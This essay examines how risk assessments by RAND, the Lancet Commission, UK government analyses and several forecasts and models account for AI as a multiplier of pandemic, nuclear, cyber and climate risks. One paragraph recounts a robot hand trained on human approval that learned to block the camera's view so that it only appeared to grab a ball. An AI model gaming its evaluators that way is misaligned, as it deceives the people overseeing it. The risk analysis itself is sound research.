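In 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Congress listed six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The law's definition of global catastrophic risk, as quoted by the Washington think tank AEI, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization". The definition sets no minimum death toll, so a disaster that killed far less than a tenth of humanity could qualify.

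The department turned to RAND, a nonprofit research organization that runs an analysis centre for it. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) draws on unclassified studies to summarize what researchers know about the six threats. It addresses the same questions for each, including how likely the threat is, how it will change over the next decade and how good the evidence is. It considers damage to ecosystems, societies and human capabilities as well as deaths.

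| Threat | Likelihood | Change in the next decade | What AI could do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing | Not applicable |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing | Cause mistakes in a crisis, or make a first strike look safe |
| Severe pandemic | No overall estimate | Increasing | Help someone design a pathogen, or help scientists develop vaccines |
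| Climate change | 2 °C of warming likely; more than 4 °C under 1% | Increasing | Use energy and speed up resource extraction, or help cut emissions |
| Asteroid or comet | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years | Constant or decreasing | Help astronomers detect it |
| Supervolcano | About every 15,000 years | Constant | Help scientists monitor it |

Willis and colleagues regard AI as fundamentally different from the other five threats, which include asteroid impacts and pandemics, because it has no physical effect of its own. In their view, it does damage by worsening other threats, "like pouring gas on a fire", and they expect it to worsen mainly those that come from human decisions.

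Treating AI as a multiplier of other threats fits awkwardly with the assessment's method, which covers only the direct effects of each threat. The assessment acknowledges that indirect effects matter too, and it describes nearly all of AI's effects as indirect. AI has its own chapter because Congress listed it, and much of that chapter covers how AI affects the other threats.

They describe two ways in which AI could amplify a disaster. Someone who wants to cause a disaster could use AI to find information or weaknesses. An AI system could also fail while running something important, often because the goal its designers gave it only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment they recount, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked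 like a grab.

Willis and colleagues think the least likely way for AI to cause a nuclear war is through a launch that no human intended. They find it much more likely that a leader would order a strike after AI wrongly reported an incoming attack. A government might also deliberately strike first because it overestimated its ability to find and destroy an enemy's weapons with AI. This ranking is the team's judgement, since nobody has data on any of these events.

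Willis and colleagues' evidence on pandemics is weaker than it looks, because their main example concerns chemical weapons. In that 2022 experiment, researchers rewarded AI drug-discovery software for toxicity and obtained designs for possible chemical weapons. Chemical weapons such as nerve agents do not spread from person to person, so the experiment shows that design software can suggest poisons, but not that it could help cause a pandemic. Willis and colleagues also stress that anyone with such a design would still have to make the substance.

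Willis and colleagues judge AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans already are. For example, an AI farming system designed only to maximize harvests might clear forests, as farmers do now. If AI made the same bad decisions as the people it replaced, the risk ratio would be 1, meaning AI would not increase the risk. The ratio would be higher if AI made such decisions faster or on a larger scale, but Willis and colleagues do not say whether they expect this.

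They were sceptical about direct AI hazards. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take over from humans within 30 years, and described such scenarios as philosophical thought exercises. Their examples of advanced AI included GPT-4, which is far less capable than the systems of 2026.

### Why RAND gave no probability for AI

Willis and colleagues estimated how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but gave no figure of their own for an AI catastrophe. They called the risk "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the important causes fit together or what probabilities to assign to them. They doubted that even a carefully structured survey of experts would help, because the threat is so new. They quoted surveys of AI researchers only to show what those researchers think.

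They also argue that ranking the six threats by probability would hide how different the evidence is. Geologists can count past eruptions, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The team instead offers storylines, which are step-by-step accounts of how a disaster could unfold. A storyline shows planners where they could intervene and which steps researchers understand least. Like the causal arguments for AI as a multiplier, it does not show how large the risk is.

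Their main conclusion about amplification was that there was too little evidence to suggest that AI's effects on other risks would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they studied. Elsewhere they warn that low confidence is different from low probability, so this conclusion is not evidence that AI would not cause a catastrophe.

Their rating of the trend is also inconsistent. In their summary table, they rate the risk from AI as "increasing", as they do for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. But in the accompanying text, they write that the uncertainties are too large to determine the change with any confidence. An official who read only the table would think the team had reached a firmer finding than it had.

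Willis and colleagues think 2 °C of warming is likely and would be catastrophic for some regions but not for the whole world. Warming of more than 4 °C could be catastrophic globally, but they put its probability below 1%. They also describe climate change as a multiplier of other risks, because people and animals move as temperatures rise, which mixes populations and helps diseases reach new regions.

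### How the chapters divided the work

Giving AI a separate chapter affected the advice. Willis and colleagues included a table of ways to prevent each threat, limit the damage and recover afterwards. For AI, they listed nothing under limiting the damage and called recovery "not applicable" because they could not tell what form the catastrophe would take. But if AI mainly worsens pandemics and wars, then faster vaccine development, shelters and food stockpiles, all listed in the table under other threats, would limit the damage or help people recover.

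The chapter on nuclear war likewise attributes the growing danger mainly to larger arsenals, weaker arms control and worse relations between governments. It briefly mentions that AI might upset the balance between nuclear powers, but most of the analysis of AI and nuclear weapons is in the AI chapter. An official who read only the nuclear chapter would learn very little about AI's role in the risk.

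One diagram by Willis and colleagues divides AI into two entries, one for "AI's effects on existing risks" and another for artificial general intelligence that pursues the wrong goals. It splits climate change in much the same way, between natural hazards that warming makes worse and the crossing of global climate thresholds. These splits are useful because different parts of a threat call for different plans. Willis and colleagues argue that the US government could already organize useful responses to stronger hurricanes, but would need new institutions and methods to deal with global thresholds.

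### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a much broader assessment by its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health. Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, chaired the Commission. It could choose which threats to assess, whereas Congress had set RAND's list.

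The Commission seems to have added AI to its list of threats late. When IHME (2022) announced the project, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, changes in population, high body weight and drug-resistant infections, and allowed for others that might emerge. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, which summarises a pre-publication interview with him, describes malicious use of AI as a "wildcard" alongside the factors the Commission had modelled.

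By publication, AI had gone from a wildcard to one of the two gravest threats. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the Commission found "extinction potential" before 2100 in malicious AI, including AI used to create bioweapons, and in nuclear conflict followed by famine, though it considered both outcomes unlikely. The other 15 threats are climate change, air pollution, conventional war, natural pandemics, drug-resistant infections, malnutrition in children, the collapse of international health aid, income inequality, poor education, obesity, high blood pressure, smoking, heavy drinking, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing.

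The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely to cause extinction this century. It also left out mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things) because nobody has made any and it was too early to estimate the danger.

### How the Commission measured avoidable harm

The Commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Covid-19 caused about 500 million DALYs. In the Commission's main forecast, disease and injury of all kinds will cause 246 billion DALYs worldwide between 2025 and 2100.

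For each threat, the Commission modelled a best and a worst plausible future. It treated the gap between them as the harm that policy could still prevent (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). Obesity had the largest gap, at 23.1 billion DALYs, equivalent to about 46 Covid-19 pandemics.

The avoidable burden, which is the gap between the worst and best futures, is larger than the burden governments could prevent relative to their current path. In an invented example, a threat causes 40 billion DALYs in the worst future, 25 billion in the expected one and 15 billion in the best. The avoidable burden is 25 billion, but good policy could prevent only 10 billion of the DALYs expected on the current path. The other 15 billion is the added burden if governments let things get worse. The measure is useful for choosing priorities because it shows how much depends on policy, but it does not forecast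 how much damage a threat will do.

Threats generally needed a billion DALYs to make the list, though accounts of the rule differ. According to Dockrill, each of the 15 threats had more than a billion *avoidable* DALYs. Anderson quotes Kanem applying the threshold to the burden in the main forecast. A threat that does great harm in every plausible future could meet the threshold as Kanem applies it but not as Dockrill describes it.

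A smaller population loses fewer healthy years in total, so a lower number of DALYs does not always mean that people are healthier. In the Commission's models, better education reduces DALYs partly by improving health and partly by slowing population growth.

The Commission was right to put the two extinction threats in a category of their own, because DALYs are a poor measure of extinction. If 8 billion people each lost 40 years of healthy life, the total would be 320 billion DALYs, more than the whole forecast for the rest of the century, but that total leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The expected loss also depends heavily on a probability that is very hard to estimate. A one-in-100 chance of extinction would give an expected loss of 3.2 billion DALYs, well above the Commission's threshold, while a one-in-1,000 chance would give 320 million, well below it.

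The Commission had no past extinction to model, so it based its published estimate on expert opinion and forecasts from a 2022 tournament. RAND had also found the historical evidence missing, but it chose not to publish an estimate because it doubted that structured questioning of experts could produce reliable numbers for a threat as new as AI.

### Why nobody can add up the 17 burdens

The Commission calculated the burden of each threat separately, and the burdens overlap. Suppose a man with obesity and high blood pressure dies of a heart attack and loses 20 years of healthy life. If treating either condition would have saved him, the same 20 years can be counted under both, and adding the two burdens gives 40 years. Attributable fractions overlap in the same way.

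Climate change also overlaps with other entries on the list. A child who dies of hunger after a drought could count towards both climate change and childhood malnutrition, and someone killed in a war over scarce water could count towards both climate change and armed conflict. Even familiar health problems can be multipliers. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes obesity and poor mental health as "amplifying threat vulnerability".

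The entries overlap because the list mixes hazards, such as pandemics, with influences that act through hazards, such as climate change. Each entry is a reasonable subject for health policy, and the Commission's definition of a threat was, in Kanem's words, "deliberately inclusive". But the entries do not divide the world's future illness into separate parts, so showing them as slices of a pie chart would be misleading.

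### One pandemic, two possible entries

The Commission's categories separate pandemics by origin. A virus that jumps from a bat to a farmer belongs under naturally occurring pandemics, and one that somebody designs with AI belongs under malicious AI. A virus engineered without AI would fit neither category, nor would one that escaped in an ordinary laboratory accident.

Assessing natural pandemics separately from biological attacks makes sense for prevention, because monitoring farms for outbreaks helps with the first and restricting AI models helps with the second. It makes less sense for the response, because hospitals would need the same beds, masks and vaccines in either case. Doctors treating the first patients might not know where the virus came from, and investigators might never find out whether its designer had used AI. A health minister who used only the pandemic entry for planning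 would overlook pandemics that are started deliberately.

"Malicious AI" is also a narrow name for the AI entry. It covers people who misuse AI, where AI mostly amplifies another hazard, such as a pathogen, that causes the deaths. It does not obviously cover an AI system that escapes human control without anyone intending harm. But the Commission used forecasts of extinction caused by AI, which need not involve malice, so some of the probability may belong to a hazard that the name leaves out.

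Climate change also has its own entry, but among the 15 major threats below the extinction tier. This placement depends partly on the Commission's end date of 2100. In *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (2026), the science writer Julian Cribb reads the Commission as treating climate breakdown as a real extinction risk in later centuries. An assessment that ended in 2300 might have put climate change in the top tier based on the same science.

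### Britain's two lists and a foundation's yearly report

The British government separates risks by how quickly they develop. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, meaning serious emergencies. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) added 26 longer-term risks under seven themes, including biosecurity, the environment, and technology and cybersecurity. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science wrote the analysis jointly and want planners to use it alongside the register.

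Climate change suits this division well. Heatwaves are acute and the warming that makes them more common is chronic, so each document can cover its own part of the problem. AI is harder to place. *UK data, AI, finance sectors face heightened 'chronic risks,' government report says* (2025), a summary by the legal news service MLex, lists AI-enabled cybercrime among the chronic threats. Criminals may take up AI gradually, but an attack that shuts down a hospital is an emergency, and the people who plan for such attacks need to know whether AI has made them more likely.

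An entry for AI-enabled cybercrime has the advantage of naming both the harm and AI's part in it. Police and security agencies already have staff who deal with cybercrime. But the entry would not cover damage done by an AI system when no criminal was involved.

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization that publishes a yearly report on catastrophic risks, has narrowed its treatment of AI. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) gave AI a general chapter alongside those on climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. The AI chapter in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* (2026) covers only military decision-making and presents AI as something that makes war more dangerous. The narrower subject allows more specific advice to governments and armed forces, but the chapter leaves out AI-made pathogens and most ways of losing control of AI.

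The 2026 edition covers climate change more broadly than AI. Under the heading of Earth system stability, it considers how the whole system might fail, including the risk that parts of the climate pass a tipping point. Its discussion of AI covers one use of the technology.

### Where to enter AI

An assessor can give AI a line of its own, treat it as a factor inside other lines, or do both. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose pandemics will cost the world 5 billion DALYs, and 2 billion of these would not occur without AI. Suppose loss of control over AI will cost another 1.5 billion. The true total is 6.5 billion, but the books could look like this:

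| Where the assessor enters AI | Pandemics | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a line of its own | 3 billion | 3.5 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Inside other lines | 5 billion | No entry | 5 billion |
| Both | 5 billion | 3.5 billion | 8.5 billion |

AI ranks above pandemics when the assessor lists it as a separate risk, but it disappears from the ranking when the assessor counts it under other risks, even though the actual risks are the same.

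When AI has its own line in a risk assessment, some department has to write the entry, ask for a budget and answer for the results. The assessment also has a place for direct AI hazards such as loss of control. The typical error with a separate line is to hide how much AI amplifies other risks. In the example, the pandemic line shows 3 billion DALYs when pandemics will actually cause 5 billion, so the people who buy vaccines may buy too few. The Commission risks this error by entering AI-made pathogens under AI, as RAND does by keeping most of its analysis of AI and nuclear weapons out of the nuclear chapter.

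Recording AI's effects under the other risks it worsens puts the information where the people who manage each hazard will see it. It also avoids counting the same death twice. But no one is then responsible for direct AI hazards, and in the example 1.5 billion DALYs go uncounted. The UN's hazard list has the same gap. This approach also obscures AI's overall importance. If AI raised 20 different risks by 3% each, no single entry would change enough for anyone to notice.

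A count of hazards need not list climate change separately, and the UN's list does not. The reason to list it separately has more to do with prevention. Cutting emissions reduces many climate-related hazards at once, and no flood agency or heat-health service has the power to do it. The same argument applies to some of AI's effects. A safeguard in a widely used AI model could make both cyberattacks and biological attacks harder, so it makes sense for one office to oversee it. The safeguard would do little about a general who trusts a faulty warning system, which is a matter for the defence ministry.

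Covering AI's effects both under AI and under the other risks gives the facts to everyone who needs them and makes someone responsible for direct AI hazards, but it leads to double counting. In the example, the same 2 billion DALYs appear under pandemics and under AI, so the total is 2 billion too high. RAND's assessment comes closest to this approach, since it discusses AI's effects in a separate chapter and, more briefly, in other parts of the report. The overlap does little harm there because Willis and colleagues never calculate a total. However, they do rate the trend in each threat, with four of the six rated "increasing", and a reader cannot tell how much AI contributes to the ratings for pandemics and nuclear war in addition to its own.

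Assessors could keep the benefits of both and avoid double counting by dividing the AI entry, much as RAND's diagram does. They would add up only the hazards, including loss of control over AI, and note beside each one how much of it they attribute to AI. In the example, the pandemic line would read "5 billion, of which 2 billion with AI". Loss of control would have its own 1.5 billion, and the total would be 6.5 billion. A similar note could show the part due to climate change. Deaths that required both causes would appear in both notes, but this would not affect the total.

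The notes are hard to fill in. Climate scientists have methods for estimating how much warming has changed the risk of heatwaves. For pandemics, the invented figure of 2 billion out of 5 billion corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.7, but an assessor would need a way to estimate the real ratio. Willis and colleagues considered the evidence too limited to attempt an estimate.

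## Forecasts and models that put numbers on the amplification

RAND declined to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, but other researchers have tried to estimate how much AI multiplies particular risks. Some ask forecasters how likely an event is with and without a given AI ability. Others split an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes each one. The most detailed work concerns epidemics and cybercrime.

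### The 2025 forecast of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the largest study of how experts think language models could affect biological weapons. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

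Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, first overall and then in each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had shown some new ability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% overall and 1.5% in that scenario. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

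In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% when the institute added a set of safeguards to the scenario. In that version, AI companies kept their most advanced models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) private and stopped users from getting around the models' restrictions, and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders.

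| What the experts assumed | Yearly risk | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular AI result | 0.3% | 1 | 0% | 3% |
| AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 5 | 80% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 4.2 | 76% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 | 25% | 4% |

The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for a decade. At 1.5% a year, the chance of avoiding such an epidemic is 98.5% in any one year and 0.985¹⁰, or 86%, over ten years. That leaves a 14% chance of at least one in the decade.

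The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But the experts were judging safeguards that worked and covered every leading model. If one company published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could run it without the restrictions, and only the checks on DNA orders would remain.

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be terrible but far smaller than Covid-19. The forecast therefore provides little evidence about the risk of losing a tenth of humanity, which could have a different baseline and ratio.

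### Why the risk is not simply 1.5% now

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test, which most participants had expected to happen after 2030. The yearly risk since then could differ from the conditional forecast of 1.5%, because that forecast depended on how experts imagined AI would come to pass the test. An expert who expected this in the 2030s had to imagine much faster progress than seemed likely, and may have pictured an AI that was also good at guiding people through laboratory work. If AI passes the test but helps little in the laboratory, that expert could reasonably choose a lower number.

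The institute's next survey supports this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists surveyed after AI had passed the test. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question was now slightly broader and included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Either they thought the test mattered less than the first group had, or they expected safeguards to work.

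A quarter of the new forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The median of 0.3% can make the group look much closer to agreement than it was.

The institute ran this survey alongside a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. After learning that the trial had found no significant benefit, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median forecast fell to 0.2%. Considering a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed roughly doubled forecasters' median forecast of an outbreak, to 0.7%. They expected much less improvement than that by 2030.

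They had good reason to expect the risk to grow more slowly than novices' skills. Laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs, and the institute's definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents. If accidents made up 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% and AI did not affect them, a fivefold increase in the total risk to 1.5% would mean that the risk of a deliberate epidemic had risen 13-fold, from 0.1% to 1.3%.

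The experts' overall forecast of 0.3% already allowed for some chance that AI would pass the test in time, so the ratio of 5 understates the difference between futures in which AI passes and futures in which it doesn't. If an expert put that chance at one in ten, futures in which AI passed would contribute a tenth of 1.5%, or 0.15 points, to the overall 0.3%. The other 0.15 points would come from the remaining nine-tenths of futures, so the yearly risk in those would be about 0.17%, and the ratio between the two kinds of future would be 9. Even that ratio would compare stronger AI with weaker AI, not a world with AI to a world without it.

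### The 2022 tournament

The institute had asked a broader question three years earlier. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, estimating the chances of catastrophe and extinction from several causes. They first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Both groups thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

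Anderson reports that the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the AI specialists put it at 3%. The specialists knew more about the technology, but people who choose to study a danger may have been unusually worried about it from the start. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, though mostly on questions that were settled within a few years.

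These answers are more than four years old. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no participant had seen an AI system do a day's work as a programmer or prove a major theorem. The Lancet Commission still relied on them in 2026. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe probably the best in the world, though it acknowledges the disagreement between the groups. The forecasts may have been the best available in 2023 and still have been poor.

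The extinction figures also don't measure how much AI amplifies other risks, because forecasters did not compare the risk of a pandemic or a war with and without AI.

### Splitting an epidemic into steps

A single overall probability hides the reasoning behind it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, split the risk of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group into six quantities:

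1. How many people have a given level of scientific training.
2. What share of them could make a virus in a laboratory.
3. What share security measures would stop.
4. What share would try in a given year.
5. How often an attack would grow into an epidemic.
6. How many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti then imagined AI good enough to coach people in the laboratory and help them plan an attack. The number of people able to engineer a virus rose about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. But the yearly chance of an epidemic rose only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people were non-specialists, who Righetti assumed were less likely to try. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

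Righetti gave very wide ranges for the yearly risk, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI abilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them. The overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference, because both estimates depend on some of the same unknowns, such as how often an attack becomes an epidemic. If that happens more often than Righetti thinks, both estimates are too low by the same proportion and the ratio between them stays the same.

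Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, again about a sixfold increase. This is close to the ratio in the 2025 forecast, but the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the review, and Righetti had used data from a forecasting survey, so the two results support each other less than independent measurements would.

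Even if we knew how much AI multiplies a risk, the added danger would be uncertain because the baseline is hard to estimate. In 2017, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens at between 0.016% and 0.8%. It started from an estimate for accidents in American laboratories, doubled it to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied by four to include other countries. If AI made the risk five times as large, it would add 0.06 percentage points a year at the low end, which a government might tolerate, and 3.2 at the high end, which it would treat as an emergency.

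Critics doubt the inputs as well. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Agrawal, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on whether AI increases biological risk and found much of it speculative or limited in its methods. Putting numbers on a model does not strengthen the evidence behind it, but it does show critics which assumptions to dispute. Someone who thinks Righetti overstates how many novices could succeed in a laboratory can change that number and see how far the estimated risk falls.

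### A step-by-step model of cybercrime

Cybercrime is easier to model because it happens every day. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments. The models, from the research organization SaferAI, measure harm in dollars.

One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal a company's files, lock them and demand payment. The baseline, with little or no help from AI, comes from crime statistics, security companies' reports and expert review. It assumes that ten skilled groups each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

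10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues got the 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. Nine of the stages can fail, and the attackers have to get through all of them, so small improvements compound. If AI made success 5% more likely at each of these nine stages, the overall chance of success would rise by 55%, from 6.4% to about 10%.

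The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. The network represents AI's hacking ability by its scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. A higher score can change the chance of success at a stage, the number of criminal groups, how often they attack or how much damage they do. Nobody has data linking test scores to crime, so Murray and colleagues asked people to estimate each link.

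Each expert gives a best guess for every quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer turns each answer into a spread of possible values. It then picks an expert, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's answers, and multiplies them to get a yearly loss. Repeating this 100,000 times shows how uncertainty about the quantities affects the estimated loss.

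With the AI of October 2025, the most likely loss was $103 million, and the middle 90% of results ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could solve every task on both tests, the most likely loss was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million figure is not directly comparable to the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

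Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, to produce the estimates for the ransomware figures above and for the other eight models. They also approached 43 human cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to provide estimates for the ransomware model. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total losses much more than Claude did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

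AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models. It appeared to reduce the harm in the other two, which covered espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but the apparent reduction came partly from the method. These experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the rare, very expensive attacks and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

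The models also tend to exaggerate what AI adds, because they assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to it and that defenders do not improve their defences in response.

The October 2025 results are also out of date. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. That change raises the implied annual growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Newer models then exceeded even the faster estimate.

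AI may also change how attacks work. Murray and colleagues took the attack stages in their model from a standard list that security teams use. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to that list, but found that it had no entry for AI that runs an attack and changes its plans without a human. A model built from these stages can represent AI doing each one better, but not AI running the whole sequence. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say they do not claim the method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascades, which include the accumulative catastrophes that worry Kasirzadeh.

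Other researchers prefer less precision. Chin mapped the steps of six AI risks without numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, each covering roughly a tenfold range. It adapts a method from the nuclear and space industries, where engineers can combine known failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts. AI systems do not divide neatly into parts, and they can fail in ways nobody anticipated. A band better reflects the uncertainty when the range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, but it may hide the effect of AI entirely. For example, a risk that doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% a year would stay in a band from 0.1% to 1%.

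### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

A model built around known attacks leaves out disasters its builders didn't think of. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose looking for these with methods from insurance. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then estimate how likely each one was and what it would cost. Officials or companies would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process with new stories.

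The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind direction. With these details, each insurer can work out, for example, how many of the buildings it covers are downwind.

In the simplest version of the method, the expected yearly loss is each disaster's yearly chance multiplied by its cost, added up over all the disasters on the list. Suppose underwriters list two disasters that have never happened. They give the first a one-in-50 chance each year and a cost of $5 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million. They give the second a one-in-1,000 chance and a cost of $200 billion, for $200 million. The total is $300 million a year, whereas an estimate based only on past disasters would put both losses at zero.

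Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that a vivid story does not get a high probability just because its author finds it convincing. They argue that the process could also correct excessive fear, because some alarming stories would turn out to be very unlikely once someone had to estimate their probability. Overlapping stories could still lead to double counting, for instance if a power grid failure began with a hacker in one story and with a faulty AI model in another.

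The method also produces an expected loss rather than a risk ratio. To estimate how much AI multiplies a risk, underwriters would have to price each scenario twice, once with AI and once without. This would be fairly easy for a cyberattack on a power grid, since insurers have long experience with cyberattacks that don't involve AI.

### When AI and climate change act together

The forecasts and models above vary AI's abilities but hold climate change constant. Estimating their combined effect requires an assumption about how they interact. For example, a hypothetical disaster might have a 1% chance of happening each year, which AI alone would raise to 2% and climate change alone to 1.5%.

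| | If the effects multiply | If the effects add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with both | 1% × 2 × 1.5 = 3% | 1% + 1% + 0.5% = 2.5% |
| Reduction from removing AI | 1.5 points | 1 point |
| Reduction from removing climate change | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Reduction from removing both | 2 points | 1.5 points |

If the effects multiply, AI alone adds one point, climate change alone adds half a point, and their combination adds another half point, which disappears if either one is removed. An official who credited that last half point to both AI policy and climate policy would expect them to reduce the risk by 2.5 points in total, but they would reduce it by only 2. If the effects add, there is no shared half point to count twice.

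Effects tend to multiply when they act at different stages of the same chain of events. For example, drought might make a border crisis more likely, and faster military AI might make any crisis more likely to become a war. Effects tend to add when they open separate routes to the same disaster. Warming can start a natural pandemic by bringing animals and people into new contact, while AI might help somebody engineer a virus. Either could happen without the other, so the two risks roughly add. The damage could still multiply, however, if the same overstretched hospitals had to handle both kinds of pandemic.

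Whether the effects multiply or add matters more when the multipliers are large. The 2025 forecast has a baseline of 0.3% and a ratio of 5 for AI. If climate change alone made the same epidemics 1.5 times as likely, the joint risk would be 2.25% a year with multiplied effects and 1.65% with added effects. Researchers could find out which of these forecasters expect by asking them for the probability with neither influence, with each one alone and with both.

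### Testing forecasts of rare events

Forecasts of AI catastrophes offer almost no opportunities to check their accuracy, whereas rain forecasts offer hundreds each year. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The first is giving ten years without one a 97% chance and the second an 86% chance, so such a decade would favour the lower forecast by only 1.13 to 1. It would take about 190 years without such an epidemic to favour it by ten to one.

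Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. But 50 years without a large human-caused epidemic would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 6%, which is well above both 0.3% and 1.5%. That record would also provide no evidence about the effects of AI that did not yet exist.

Climate scientists can check their physical models against long records of temperature and rainfall. Forecasters of natural pandemics have less evidence to work with, but more than forecasters of AI-assisted pandemics. *Global health 2050* describes researchers who used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics. No such data exist on how often people with AI try to start one.

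Climate scientists have an advantage in estimating changes in heat and rain, but not in estimating the later steps from failed harvests to war. A fair assessment would compare AI's effect on war with climate change's effect on war, and estimates of both rest largely on judgement.

Researchers can still test forecasts of the earlier steps, and those tested so far have erred in both directions. The institute's first group expected AI to match top virologists on the test several years later than it did. Its second group expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the main tasks in the laboratory trial, but 5% did. Superforecasters predicted the trial result most accurately, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, predicted it least accurately. The first error would make a forecast of the overall risk too low and the second would make it too high, and nobody knows which matters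 more.

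## Experiments on AI assistance and on AI in simulated crises

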